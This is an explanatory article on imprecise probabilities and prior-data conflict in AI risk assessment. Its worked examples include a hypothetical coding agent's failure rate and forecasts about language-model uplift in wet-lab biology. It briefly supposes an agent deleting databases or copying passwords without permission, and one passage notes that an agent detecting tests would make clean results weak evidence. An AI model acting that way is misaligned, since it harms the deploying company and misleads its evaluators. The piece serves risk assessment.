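# Imprecise probabilities for AI risk when expert priors and test results disagree

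## What does it mean to give a range of probabilities instead of one number?

Imprecise probability is a family of methods in statistics and philosophy that represent uncertainty with a range of probabilities, or a set of probability distributions, where ordinary probability theory uses a single number. A forecaster using these methods might put the chance of an event between 10% and 30% and decline to pick a figure inside that range. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that many probabilities have no numerical value, and from the 1970s the philosopher Isaac Levi built a theory of belief on sets of probabilities. A 1991 book by the statistician Peter Walley spread the name, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* calls that book the most complete account of the theory until very recently.

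Claims about the safety of AI models rest partly on expert judgement and partly on tests, and the two can disagree. A model that experts expected to behave well may fail in testing, or one they thought dangerous may pass every test. A single probability can average the two kinds of evidence and hide the disagreement from readers. A range might show it, depending on how the assessor builds the range.

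### An AI agent with an unknown failure rate

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to do coding tasks. A task may occasionally end in a serious unauthorised action, such as deleting a database the agent had no permission to touch or copying passwords to an outside server. The failure rate, p, is the chance that a task drawn at random from the company's ordinary coding work ends this way. Nobody knows p, but the company has the opinions of some experts and the results of n test tasks, s of which ended in failure.

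Bayesian statistics combines a prior with test results. The prior is a probability distribution over p before the test data come in. The likelihood gives the probability of these test results for each candidate value of p. When the tasks are independent and share one failure rate, the likelihood is proportional to p^s · (1 − p)^(n − s). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. The result is the posterior, the distribution over p given the test results.

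The usual prior for a rate is the beta distribution. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, write it with two parameters that an expert can interpret, a prior guess y and a prior strength n₀. Its density is proportional to

p^(n₀·y − 1) · (1 − p)^(n₀·(1 − y) − 1)

The likelihood has the same algebraic form, so multiplying the two merely adds exponents. The posterior is therefore another beta distribution, with strength n₀ + n and mean

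(n₀·y + s) / (n₀ + n)

This is the beta-binomial model. The posterior mean, which is also the probability that the next task fails, is an average of the prior guess y and the observed failure fraction s/n, weighted by n₀ and n. The prior therefore counts as much as n₀ imaginary test results. Walter, Aslett and Coolen (2016) note in *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* that a larger n₀ also concentrates the prior around y, since the prior variance is y(1 − y)/(n₀ + 1).

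Suppose an expert guesses a failure rate of 0.2% and gives that guess the weight of 500 imaginary tasks, or one imaginary failure. The company then runs 1,000 real tasks and sees five failures, a rate of 0.5%. The posterior mean is (1 + 5)/(500 + 1,000), or 0.4%. If the expert had given the same guess the weight of 5,000 tasks, the posterior mean would have been (10 + 5)/6,000, or 0.25%. Experts rarely have a firm reason for choosing 500 over 5,000, but choosing 5,000 lowers the estimate by more than a third.

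### Randomness and ignorance

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls. Forty are white, twenty are black, and the other forty are some mix of white and black, but nobody has disclosed how many there are of each color. Someone is about to draw a ball.

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, and we know only that between 20 and 60 of them are black. Part of our uncertainty about drawing a black ball is ignorance, which we could remove by opening the urn and counting. The rest is randomness, which would remain even if we counted 35 black balls and knew the chance of black was 35%. A Bayesian who treats all 41 possible mixes as equally likely gives black a 40% chance, the same as for an urn known to hold exactly 40 black balls, although the evidence is much poorer in the first case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) makes this point with two coins, one known to be fair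 and one of unknown bias. Both receive a probability of one half for heads, whereas a set-based representation gives exactly one half to the fair coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 to the other.

Engineers distinguish aleatory uncertainty (randomness) from epistemic uncertainty (ignorance). Bradley (2019), in *Imprecise Probabilities*, describes a convention in scientific computing that represents aleatory uncertainty with one probability distribution and epistemic uncertainty with a set of them, but concedes that the classification is to some extent a matter of perspective. The distinction is fairly clear for the coding agent. The next task is random, and the model's exact output often is too, while the company's uncertainty about the value of p is epistemic.

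### Credal sets and the generalised Bayes rule

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex, that together represent a state of belief. Philosophers sometimes picture it as a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of failure therefore equals 1 minus the lower probability of success.

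A set of distributions is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Levi required convexity because he thought someone torn between two distributions should not rule out any compromise between them. In the beta model, Walter and Coolen leave it to the modeller whether to include these weighted averages or only the beta priors themselves. Both choices give the same bounds on the probability of failure on the next task.

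The assessor learns from data by applying Bayes' rule to each member of the set separately and collecting the results, a procedure Walley called the generalised Bayes rule. Suppose the company's experts will say only that their guess lies between 0.1% and 1%, still with a strength of 500. Before testing, those figures are the lower and upper probabilities of failure on the next task. After five failures in 1,000 tasks, the lowest prior yields (0.5 + 5)/1,500, about 0.37%, and the highest yields (5 + 5)/1,500, about 0.67%. Updating therefore reduces the ratio between the upper and lower bounds from ten to less than two. Walter and Coolen also let the strength vary over a range, which becomes important when prior and data are far apart.

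The same calculation appears in robust Bayesian analysis, which studies how far a Bayesian conclusion moves as the prior or the data model varies within a stated set. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) notes that updating each member of the set separately seems self-evident to robust Bayesians. Walley instead derived this rule from the requirement that a person's betting commitments be consistent with one another.

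Updating the whole set of probabilities can give a different result from updating only its end points. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, imagines a football fan who judges that a win is no more likely than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. These judgements put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. The fan then learns that the team did not lose. Updating the original set gives a win a lower probability of 1/2. Someone who had written down only the six bounds would get 2/5, because the bounds also admit distributions the fan had excluded, in which a draw is likelier than a win. A safety assessment that publishes a range without the priors behind it loses information in the same way, so later readers cannot update it correctly.

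New evidence can also widen a range. In another of Walley's examples, two coin tosses are each fair, but the second may depend on the first in any way. The probability of two heads then lies between 0 and 1/2. Suppose we learn that at least one toss came up heads. Two heads are now certain if the second toss always copies the first and impossible if it always does the opposite, so the range widens to between 0 and 1. Critics of imprecise probability consider this a flaw.

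If the experts know nothing, a range of probabilities can start at 0 to 1 and narrow as evidence comes in. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, restates Walley's problem about a closed bag of marbles of unknown colours. Six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green, red, and the question is how probable red is on a later draw. Walley's model lets the prior guess take any value between 0 and 1 but fixes the prior strength. With a strength of 2, the probability of red runs from 0 to 1 before the first draw and from 1/8 to 3/8 after the sixth. The range can narrow because the strength is fixed. If the strength had no upper limit, the set would always include priors too strong for the draws to change much, and the range would stay at 0 to 1 however many marbles were drawn.

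The same prior set, applied to the coding agent's five failures in 1,000 tasks, gives a range from 0.50% to 0.70%. This is narrower than the experts' range, even though the experts claimed to know more, because their guesses carry the weight of 500 imaginary tasks and the priors in this set carry the weight of two. The width of a range depends on how much weight the assessor gives the priors as well as how much anyone knows.

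### Four quantities that look alike

"Between X and Y per cent" can mean several different things. The table shows each one for the coding agent after five failures in 1,000 tasks. The two middle rows use the single prior with a guess of 0.2% and a strength of 500, and the last row uses the experts' set of priors.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | The output of a procedure that captures the true failure rate in at least 95% of repeated test series | 0.16% to 1.16% |
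| 95% credible interval | An interval that contains p with 95% probability, according to one posterior | 0.15% to 0.78% |
| Distribution over probabilities | The whole posterior for p, whose mean is the probability of failure on the next task | Mean of 0.40% |
| Range from a credal set | The lower and upper probability of failure on the next task | 0.37% to 0.67% |

A confidence interval needs no prior. It is a frequentist method, and frequentist methods do not treat the unknown parameter as a random variable (*AOS 4 Lecture 1*). The 95% means that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals produced this way would contain the true value. It is not the probability that p lies in this particular interval. A credible interval does give that probability, but only for someone who accepts the single prior used to compute it.

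The ends of the credal range are the answers that two different priors give to the same question. The range has no stated probability of containing p, and p may well lie outside it. It can be narrower than the credible interval because it measures how much the conclusion depends on the prior, while the credible interval measures how uncertain p remains after someone chooses a prior. An assessor can report both kinds of uncertainty by computing a credible interval for every prior in the set. In the example, these intervals together run from about 0.13% to 1.1%.

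A distribution over probabilities causes the most confusion because it looks like an admission of ignorance. Someone unsure whether the chance of failure is 0.1% or 1% may spread probability over the values in between. But their probability of failure on the next task is the average of that distribution, which is a single number as precise as any other point estimate. Walley (1996) objects in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* that the choice of distribution is arbitrary. In the football case, maximum entropy, a popular rule that picks the most evenly spread distribution available, gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. It would give the same answer to someone who knew nothing about the match, and other rules give different answers.

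### Why evidence may fail to fix one number

Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguishes two reasons for giving a set of probabilities. The first, which he calls imprecision, is that a person may hold one exact probability that nobody, including that person, can measure exactly. The set then lists the candidates for it, and orthodox Bayesians accept this use. The second, indeterminacy, is more radical. A person may understand the evidence completely and conclude that any single number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Levi's example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The count justifies a probability of 1/3 for red but no particular figure for black, so Levi treats every value from 0 to 2/3 as permissible. He thought this held even for superhuman reasoners, because thinking cannot supply the missing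 evidence. Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, keeps the Bayesian updating rule and drops only the requirement that the set have a single member.

Walley reached a similar view by way of betting. He wrote that Bayesians assume a person always has one rate at which they would bet either for or against an event, and he called this assumption the "dogma of precision". Suppose a ticket pays £1,000 if the coding agent fails on its next task. On Walley's reading, someone whose lower and upper probabilities of failure are 0.37% and 0.67% is committed to buying the ticket at any price below about £3.70 and selling it at any price above about £6.70. Between those prices they are committed to neither, and need some further rule to choose. For Walley, the range need not contain a hidden correct probability. The agent may still have one true failure rate, provided that the company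 has defined its ordinary coding work clearly enough, but the present evidence may not support a single probability of failure.

A range of probabilities can be wide because evidence is scarce or because it conflicts. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* lists both among the causes of indeterminacy, and they call for different responses. Walley tentatively proposed using the gap between upper and lower probability to measure how much evidence there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the case of two equally reliable witnesses, one testifying that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. The gap is then wide even though there is plenty of evidence. Likewise, a range of 0.1% to 5% for the coding agent could come from a company that has run only a handful of tests, or from one that has run a thousand and found that they contradict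 its experts.

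## When do expert expectations and test results really conflict?

Test results rarely match an expert's guess exactly, and small gaps mean little. An expert who puts the coding agent's failure rate at 0.5% expects two failures in 400 test tasks, but none or four would hardly be surprising. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, reserve the term "prior-data conflict" for cases where the prior puts most of its probability on values that make the observed data surprising, and values it almost rules out would explain the data well.

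### Comparing the data with what the prior predicted

A prior for the failure rate is also a forecast of the test results. For each candidate value of p, the assessor works out how probable each number of failures would be, then averages these probabilities using the prior as weights. Statisticians call the result the prior predictive distribution. With a beta prior of guess y and strength n₀, the number of failures in n tasks has

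mean n·y and variance n·y(1 − y) · (n₀ + n)/(n₀ + 1)

The part before the fraction is the variance there would be if p were exactly y. The fraction adds the expert's uncertainty about p.

Suppose the expert gives the 0.5% guess a strength of 500, and the company runs 400 tasks. The prior predicts 2 failures, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. The company sees 12 failures, which is more than five standard deviations above the prediction.

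Evans and Moshonov's check adds up the predicted probabilities of every outcome that was no more likely than the one observed. A small total is evidence of conflict. For 12 failures, the total is about 0.0009, or one in 1,100. Counting standard deviations would exaggerate the surprise, because a result this far out has less than one chance in a million under a normal distribution, whereas the prior predictive distribution is skewed and has a much longer upper tail. Evans and Moshonov give an example with ten trials and a prior centred on a 20% success rate. Nine successes give a total of about 0.0001, which is a clear conflict, and one success gives 0.74, which is no conflict.

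The result depends on both the expert's guess and their confidence in it. If the expert had given the 0.5% guess a strength of only 50, the same 12 failures would score about 0.04, which is unusual but not shocking. A flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, can never conflict with the results of a fixed number of tests. An assessor with a credal set can run the check on each prior in it. For guesses between 0.1% and 1%, all with a strength of 500, the score for 12 failures ranges from about 0.00001 at the lowest guess to just over 0.01 at the highest, so even the most pessimistic of these priors fits the data poorly.

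Evans and Moshonov check the model of the data before they check the prior. If 10 of the 12 failures came from a single badly configured test environment, the tasks lacked the independence that the beta-binomial model requires, and comparing the number of failures with the prior makes little sense.

The check's result can depend on when the tester planned to stop. Suppose a tester with a flat prior runs tasks until the first failure, which comes on task 100. The check gives 0.01, which suggests a conflict. If the tester had planned exactly 100 tasks and seen one failure, it would give 1, although Bayes' rule produces the same posterior in both cases. For continuous measurements, the result can also change with how the analyst summarises the data. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) offers an alternative that avoids this second problem by measuring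 how far the posterior has moved from the prior. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) concludes that there is probably no definitive method.

A conflict can also be real but harmless if there is enough data. If the company ran 40,000 tasks and saw 1,200 failures, the data would be even more surprising under the prior, but the prior would barely affect the estimate. The posterior mean would be 2.97%, against an observed 3%. With 12 failures in 400 tasks, the prior has a large effect. The posterior mean is 1.6%, and the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.9% to 2.5%, which excludes both the expert's 0.5% and the observed 3%. In *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict*, Walter (2013) warns that models of this kind usually average the prior and the data even when they conflict, which produces false certainty. He develops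 sets of priors that respond more cautiously.

Some Bayesians see no need to check a prior for conflict with the data, since a prior that honestly states someone's beliefs need not change because the data were surprising. Evans and Moshonov accept that the person may keep the prior, but reply that others who use the analysis should still know about the conflict and how it affects the conclusions. Their reply seems right for safety claims, since the readers of an assessment often do not share the beliefs of the experts behind it.

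### Four explanations for a conflict

The check shows that the prior and the data fit badly together, but not which is wrong. Walter points out that a biased measurement procedure can produce the same pattern as a bad prior. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* also lists the assumed form of the likelihood and other structural assumptions as possible causes. When the company sees 12 failures where its experts expected two, there are four main explanations.

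The experts may have been wrong, perhaps because they based their guess on an older model that took fewer risks. The company can look at their record on similar forecasts and ask how they arrived at 0.5%. The best evidence would come from carefully monitoring a random sample of real tasks. A failure rate near 3% in that sample would be a strong reason to doubt the experts' estimate.

Or the tests may not represent real use. Suppose half the test tasks involved moving databases, which makes up only 2% of the company's work, and 11 of the 12 failures happened in that half. The failure rate is then 5.5% on database tasks and 0.5% on the rest. Weighted by the company's mix of work, the overall rate is 0.6%, close to what the experts said. The company could discover this mismatch by comparing the failures with its usage logs, as long as the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

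Chance is a third possibility. A result that scores one in 1,100 is rare, but a laboratory that runs the check on a thousand questions should expect about one such result even if every prior is sound. The laboratory can address this by repeating the test with 400 new tasks. About two failures would be expected under the experts' guess, compared with about 12 at the first test's rate. Rerunning the original 400 tasks would give weaker evidence, because any bad luck in the choice of tasks would carry over.

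Finally, the experts and the testers may have estimated different quantities. The experts may have been thinking of actions that do damage, while the graders counted every attempt, including those that a permission check blocked. Both figures could then be correct. Comparing the written definitions may be enough to settle this, but it is better to have the experts predict the test score before anyone runs the test. If they forecast 3% on the test and 0.5% in real use, 12 failures would not conflict with their view.

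### Novices in a wet lab

In summer 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models help beginners with practical biology. The concern was that a model might give untrained people the skills to make a dangerous virus. Models already did well on written biology tests, but nobody knew whether they could help beginners succeed in a wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals.

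Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. The main outcome was the share who completed three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate on its own. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

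Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second (the risk ratio) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters and with models more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

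The language models looked better on other measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all of the study's five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a Bayesian model. They estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it deserves less weight than an analysis planned in advance.

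In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, who predicted the results before they were known. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
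|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and were furthest from the result, though 17 people are too few to conclude much about virologists in general.

The size of the conflict depends on how confident the forecasters were, which a median does not show. A forecaster who gave 27% a strength of 10 would have put the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people at about 4%. With a strength of 100, the chance would have been less than one in 10,000. In the model group, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 13%, far below the median forecast of 27%. In the internet group, it runs from about 2% to 15%, which includes the median forecast of 12%.

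The forecasters may have been right about the relative benefit. Their medians imply that language models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's confidence interval for the risk ratio. The trial contradicts the forecast that about a quarter of novices with models would succeed, but it is much weaker evidence against the forecast that models would double their chances. Hong and colleagues designed the study for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the low rates they saw, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

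The forecasters predicted the trial's own outcome, so different definitions cannot explain this conflict. Chance may explain why the model group did slightly worse, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 27% and 5.2%. The forecasters evidently overestimated how easy the work was for beginners, how useful the models were, or both.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' conversations with the models, helps to separate these. It found that the models often gave wrong advice in the DNA assembly task. Of the 60 people in the model group who got as far as requesting materials, only 29 made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. These figures suggest that bad advice was a large part of the problem, though many observers had blamed a lack of hands-on skill.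 The models of 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the result may already be out of date.

It is harder to judge whether the trial represents real use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and collaborated on the trial, suggests that the trial may underestimate what models can do for people outside a study, who have longer to learn to use them. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project.

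Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that in 2028 a disease outbreak of human origin would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. This small change seems reasonable, since novices' laboratory skills are only one of many things that affect the risk of an outbreak.

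The spread of the outbreak forecasts also narrowed considerably. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The narrower spread is weak evidence that the trial resolved the disagreement, because the survey cannot separate the trial's effect from other possible causes. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and some may have learned from them while others may have moved towards the group just to conform. Twelve of the original forecasters had also dropped out.

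### A virology test that models passed early

Another group of experts had made the opposite mistake. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%. Respondents then estimated the risk if AI models reached various levels of skill. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it.

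Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a follow-up comparison found that OpenAI's o3 had already crossed the threshold by April 2025, within months of the survey. METR reports that o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

The experts' two estimates show how surprising this should have been. If a person's beliefs are consistent, their overall risk estimate must be at least their estimate under the condition multiplied by the probability they give the condition. Someone who estimates 0.3% overall and 1.5% under the condition must therefore think the condition is at most 20% likely, though the medians of a group need not obey this rule. The beta-binomial check does not apply to a single event such as o3's score, but a forecaster can apply the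 same idea by looking up the probability they had given to the event happening that early and treating a very small one as a conflict.

Taken literally, the forecast implied that the median expert should now put the risk at 1.5%, five times the earlier figure. Some evidence suggests that experts did not raise their estimates this much. Parry and colleagues began their work in August 2025, after o3 had reached the threshold, and the median in their first survey was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different panels and defined the event slightly differently.

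They may have had good reasons. The earlier panel expected safeguards to help a great deal. Its median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. In addition, a conditional forecast is a guide to what someone should believe only if they learn that the condition is true and learn nothing else relevant. By early 2026, anyone following the subject had also learned that models with excellent test scores had not clearly helped beginners in the laboratory.

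### What the two results measure

Experts had reason to raise their estimates of epidemic risk after the virology test and to lower them after the wet-lab trial. But the two results are compatible, because a model can answer an expert's question well and still be of little use to a novice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a recent language model, states that the virology test measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. It reports results for only the 107 of 279 questions that need no images. Hong and colleagues note that experts wrote the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong.

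*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) falls between the two. It gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with no laboratory work. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it made no clear difference on one test of long written answers. Across these studies, models scored very well on their own, helped novices considerably on computer-based problems, and had little clear effect in the laboratory. Each step away from the written test adds something that can go wrong, such as a badly worded question or a contaminated dish of cells.

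The experts who tied the test score to a 1.5% risk may have assumed that most of these steps would follow once a model had the knowledge. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median forecaster gave a similar figure, 1.3%, only when asked to imagine that half of the participants in a trial completed the core tasks. At a 5% success rate, close to the real result, the median forecast was 0.3%. If the earlier experts thought similarly, their 1.5% estimate applied to models far more useful in the laboratory than those of mid-2025.

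A single range, such as 0.2% to 1.5%, would hide that the upper figure depends on an assumption about laboratory work that the trial has weakened, while the lower one depends on a trial of models that are now more than a year old. Repeating the trial with current models would show whether their better advice now helps people in the laboratory. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median forecast that only 7% of the model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. The improvements that Rodriguez and colleagues found in newer models suggest that those forecasts could be too low.

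## How should an estimate respond when the prior and the data conflict?

Finding out why a test surprised the experts can take weeks, and the company may need an estimate of the coding agent's failure rate before then. Combining the expert's guess of 0.5%, at a strength of 500, with the 12 failures in 400 tasks gave a posterior mean of 1.6%, which neither source supports. The expert had put the chance of a rate that high below 1%, and an agent with that rate would fail 12 or more times in 400 tasks only about 3% of the time.

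The posterior also doesn't show how much the prior and the data disagreed. Imagine another expert who guessed 1.5%, also with a strength of 500, and then saw seven failures in 400 tasks, a rate of 1.75%, close to the guess. Both experts have the same posterior, because the first expert's 2.5 imaginary failures plus 12 real ones total 14.5, as do the second expert's 7.5 plus 7. *Statistics and Imprecise Probabilities* (Augustin, 2022) gives a similar example with measurements of an average. Prior guesses of −0.1, −1 and −10 are paired with sample means of 0.025, 0.25 and 2.5. The gap between guess and data grows a hundredfold, but the posterior has the same mean and variance each time.

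Using a set of priors does not necessarily make an estimate more cautious when the data conflict with them. Suppose the experts' guesses run from 0.1% to 1%, all with a strength of 500. After two failures in 400 tasks, which is about what they expected, the probability of failure on the next task lies between 0.28% and 0.78%. After 12 failures, more than any of them expected, it lies between 1.39% and 1.89%. Both ranges are 0.5 percentage points wide, because the width is 500 · (1% − 0.1%)/(500 + 400), which does not depend on the number of failures. Walter and Augustin (2009), in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference*, showed that a class of popular models has this fault. They wanted a model that gives cautious answers "if, and only if, caution is needed".

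### Letting the prior strength vary

Walley had already suggested a remedy in 1991: letting the prior strength vary as well as the guess. Suppose the company decides that its experts' opinions are worth between 100 and 1,000 test tasks. With guesses from 0.1% to 1%, the range is now 0.21% to 0.86% after two failures. After 12 failures, it is 0.93% to 2.6%, which is more than twice as wide.

The extra width appears because the data move some priors further than others. After two failures, the observed rate of 0.5% lies among the experts' guesses, and the strongest priors give both ends of the range. After 12 failures, every prior moves up towards the observed rate of 3%, but the prior with a guess of 0.1% and a strength of 1,000 only reaches 0.93%, while the one with a guess of 1% and a strength of 100 reaches 2.6%.

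Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011), in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences*, give a formula for the width. Let the guesses run from a to b and the strengths from m to M, and let d be the distance from the observed failure fraction s/n to the nearest guess, or zero if s/n lies between a and b. In this notation,

width = M(b − a)/(M + n) + d · n(M − m)/((m + n)(M + n))

The first term is the width that the strongest priors alone would give. The second is the effect of the conflict and is proportional to d. In the example, the first term is 0.64 points whatever the test results. The second is zero after two failures and 1.03 points after 12, when the observed 3% is two points above the highest guess. If m equals M, the second term disappears, and conflict again has no effect on the width.

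As with a single prior, the effect of a conflict fades as data accumulate. With only 400 tasks, the range of 0.93% to 2.6% leaves out the observed rate of 3%, because even the most flexible experts' opinions count as much as 100 tasks, and none of them thought the rate was above 1%. With 1,200 failures in 40,000 tasks, again a rate of 3%, the range shrinks to between 2.93% and 3.00%.

The assessor only has to do the calculation at the four corners of the prior set, where the guess and the strength both take extreme values. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses this shortcut with a related model to judge how well a collection of test scenarios matches the conditions an autonomous system will meet.

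### Worried experts and clean tests

Now suppose the experts are worried but the tests are reassuring. The experts' guesses run from 2% to 10%, with strengths from 50 to 500, and the company runs 1,000 tasks without a failure. The probability of failure on the next task then lies between about 0.1% and 3.3%. The lower figure, 1/1,050, comes from a guess of 2% with a strength of 50, and the upper, 50/1,500, comes from a guess of 10% with a strength of 500.

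In percentage points, the conflict adds little here, since the first term of the formula is 2.7 points and the second is 0.6. If 50 of the 1,000 tasks had failed, in line with the experts' guesses, the range would have been almost as wide, from 4.0% to 6.7%. But the upper end of that range is 1.7 times the lower end, compared with 35 times after the clean tests. For rare failures, this ratio is often more useful than the width in percentage points, because a company would treat one failure in a thousand tasks very differently from one in thirty.

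The ratio of the upper end to the lower end can also mislead. In the earlier example with optimistic experts, it fell from four after two failures to 2.8 after 12, so the conflict made the estimate look more precise. An assessor who wants readers to notice a conflict should therefore report the second term of the formula separately, or the result of a conflict check, rather than rely on the width of the range.

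Another weakness of the worried experts' range is that its upper end, 3.3%, comes from a prior that predicted the data very poorly. That prior predicted about 100 failures in 1,000 tasks and gave a clean result a chance of less than one in a trillion trillion, while the prior behind the 0.1% figure gave it a chance of almost 5%. Both remain in the set because the generalised Bayes rule updates each prior separately, without comparing how well they predicted the data. The same thing happens with the optimistic experts, where the prior behind the lower figure of 0.93% had given 12 or more failures a chance of about one in four million.

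The company could fairly object that the 3.3% figure depends on an opinion the tests have discredited. A cautious regulator might reply that the tests discredit it only if they were sound. If the agent can tell when it is being tested, a clean record is much weaker evidence, and the pessimistic expert may have been right. How long to keep such a prior is a matter of judgement, but while it is kept, the company would need 4,500 clean tasks to bring the upper figure down to 1%.

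### Other shapes for the set of priors

Walley's model widens the estimate when caution is needed, but it sometimes does so unnecessarily. The widening starts as soon as the observed rate falls outside the range of the experts' guesses, which the model treats as a conflict however few tests there have been. If the highest guess is 1%, five failures in 400 tasks (1.25%) widen the estimate, though an expert who guessed 1% would expect four failures and not be surprised by five. Walter and colleagues point out that a single test almost always produces a conflict, because the observed rate after one task is either 0% or 100%. They call it "somewhat picky" to treat seven successes in ten as a conflict when the highest guess is 60%.

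A second defect is that prior strength determines both how much the experts' guesses count against the data and how wide the range is when the two agree. After two failures in 400 tasks, raising the upper limit on strength from 1,000 to 2,000 widens the range from 0.64 to 0.75 points. Experts who are more confident in their guesses therefore produce a less precise conclusion, even when the tests support them.

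One repair is to change which guesses go with which strengths. In Walley's model, every guess can have every strength, so the set of priors forms a rectangle on a graph of guess against strength. Walter and colleagues suggest starting from a thought experiment instead. The assessor imagines a test result that would agree with the experts, decides what range it should lead to, and works backwards to the priors that would produce that range. Suppose two failures in 400 tasks should give a range of 0.4% to 0.8%, and strengths run from 200 to 1,000. The guesses must then run from 0.2% to 1.4% at the lowest strength, but only from 0.36% to 0.92% at the highest. The set narrows like an anteater's snout, which gives it its name. It allows for small disagreements better than the rectangle does when there are fewer tests than in the thought experiment, but allows for them even less when there are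 more.

It is unclear which shape is right, and Walter finds the arguments for the two similarly convincing. An expert might give a wide range of guesses when their opinion carries little weight and a narrow range when it carries a lot, as in the anteater set. But they might be more careful about giving a narrow range when it will carry more weight.

*Weighted inference* separates the two roles of prior strength. The assessor analyzes the test results once on their own and once with the experts' opinion added, then averages the two analyses using a range of weights. For s failures in n tasks, the first analysis gives a range from s/(n + 1) to (s + 1)/(n + 1). If the experts' opinion is worth s₁ failures in n₁ imaginary tasks, the second gives a range from (s₁ + s)/(n₁ + n + 1) to (s₁ + s + 1)/(n₁ + n + 1). The final range covers the averages for every weight the assessor allows. If all weights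 from 0 to 1 are allowed, this range always includes the observed failure rate.

The table applies these methods to the coding agent. Weighted inference treats the experts' opinion as equivalent to observing two failures in 400 tasks. The starting priors differ somewhat between methods, so the changes across columns are more informative than the differences between rows.

| Method | After 2 failures in 400 | After 12 failures in 400 |
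|---|---|---|
| Guesses of 0.1% to 1%, strength 500 | 0.28% to 0.78% | 1.39% to 1.89% |
| Same guesses, strength 100 to 1,000 | 0.21% to 0.86% | 0.93% to 2.60% |
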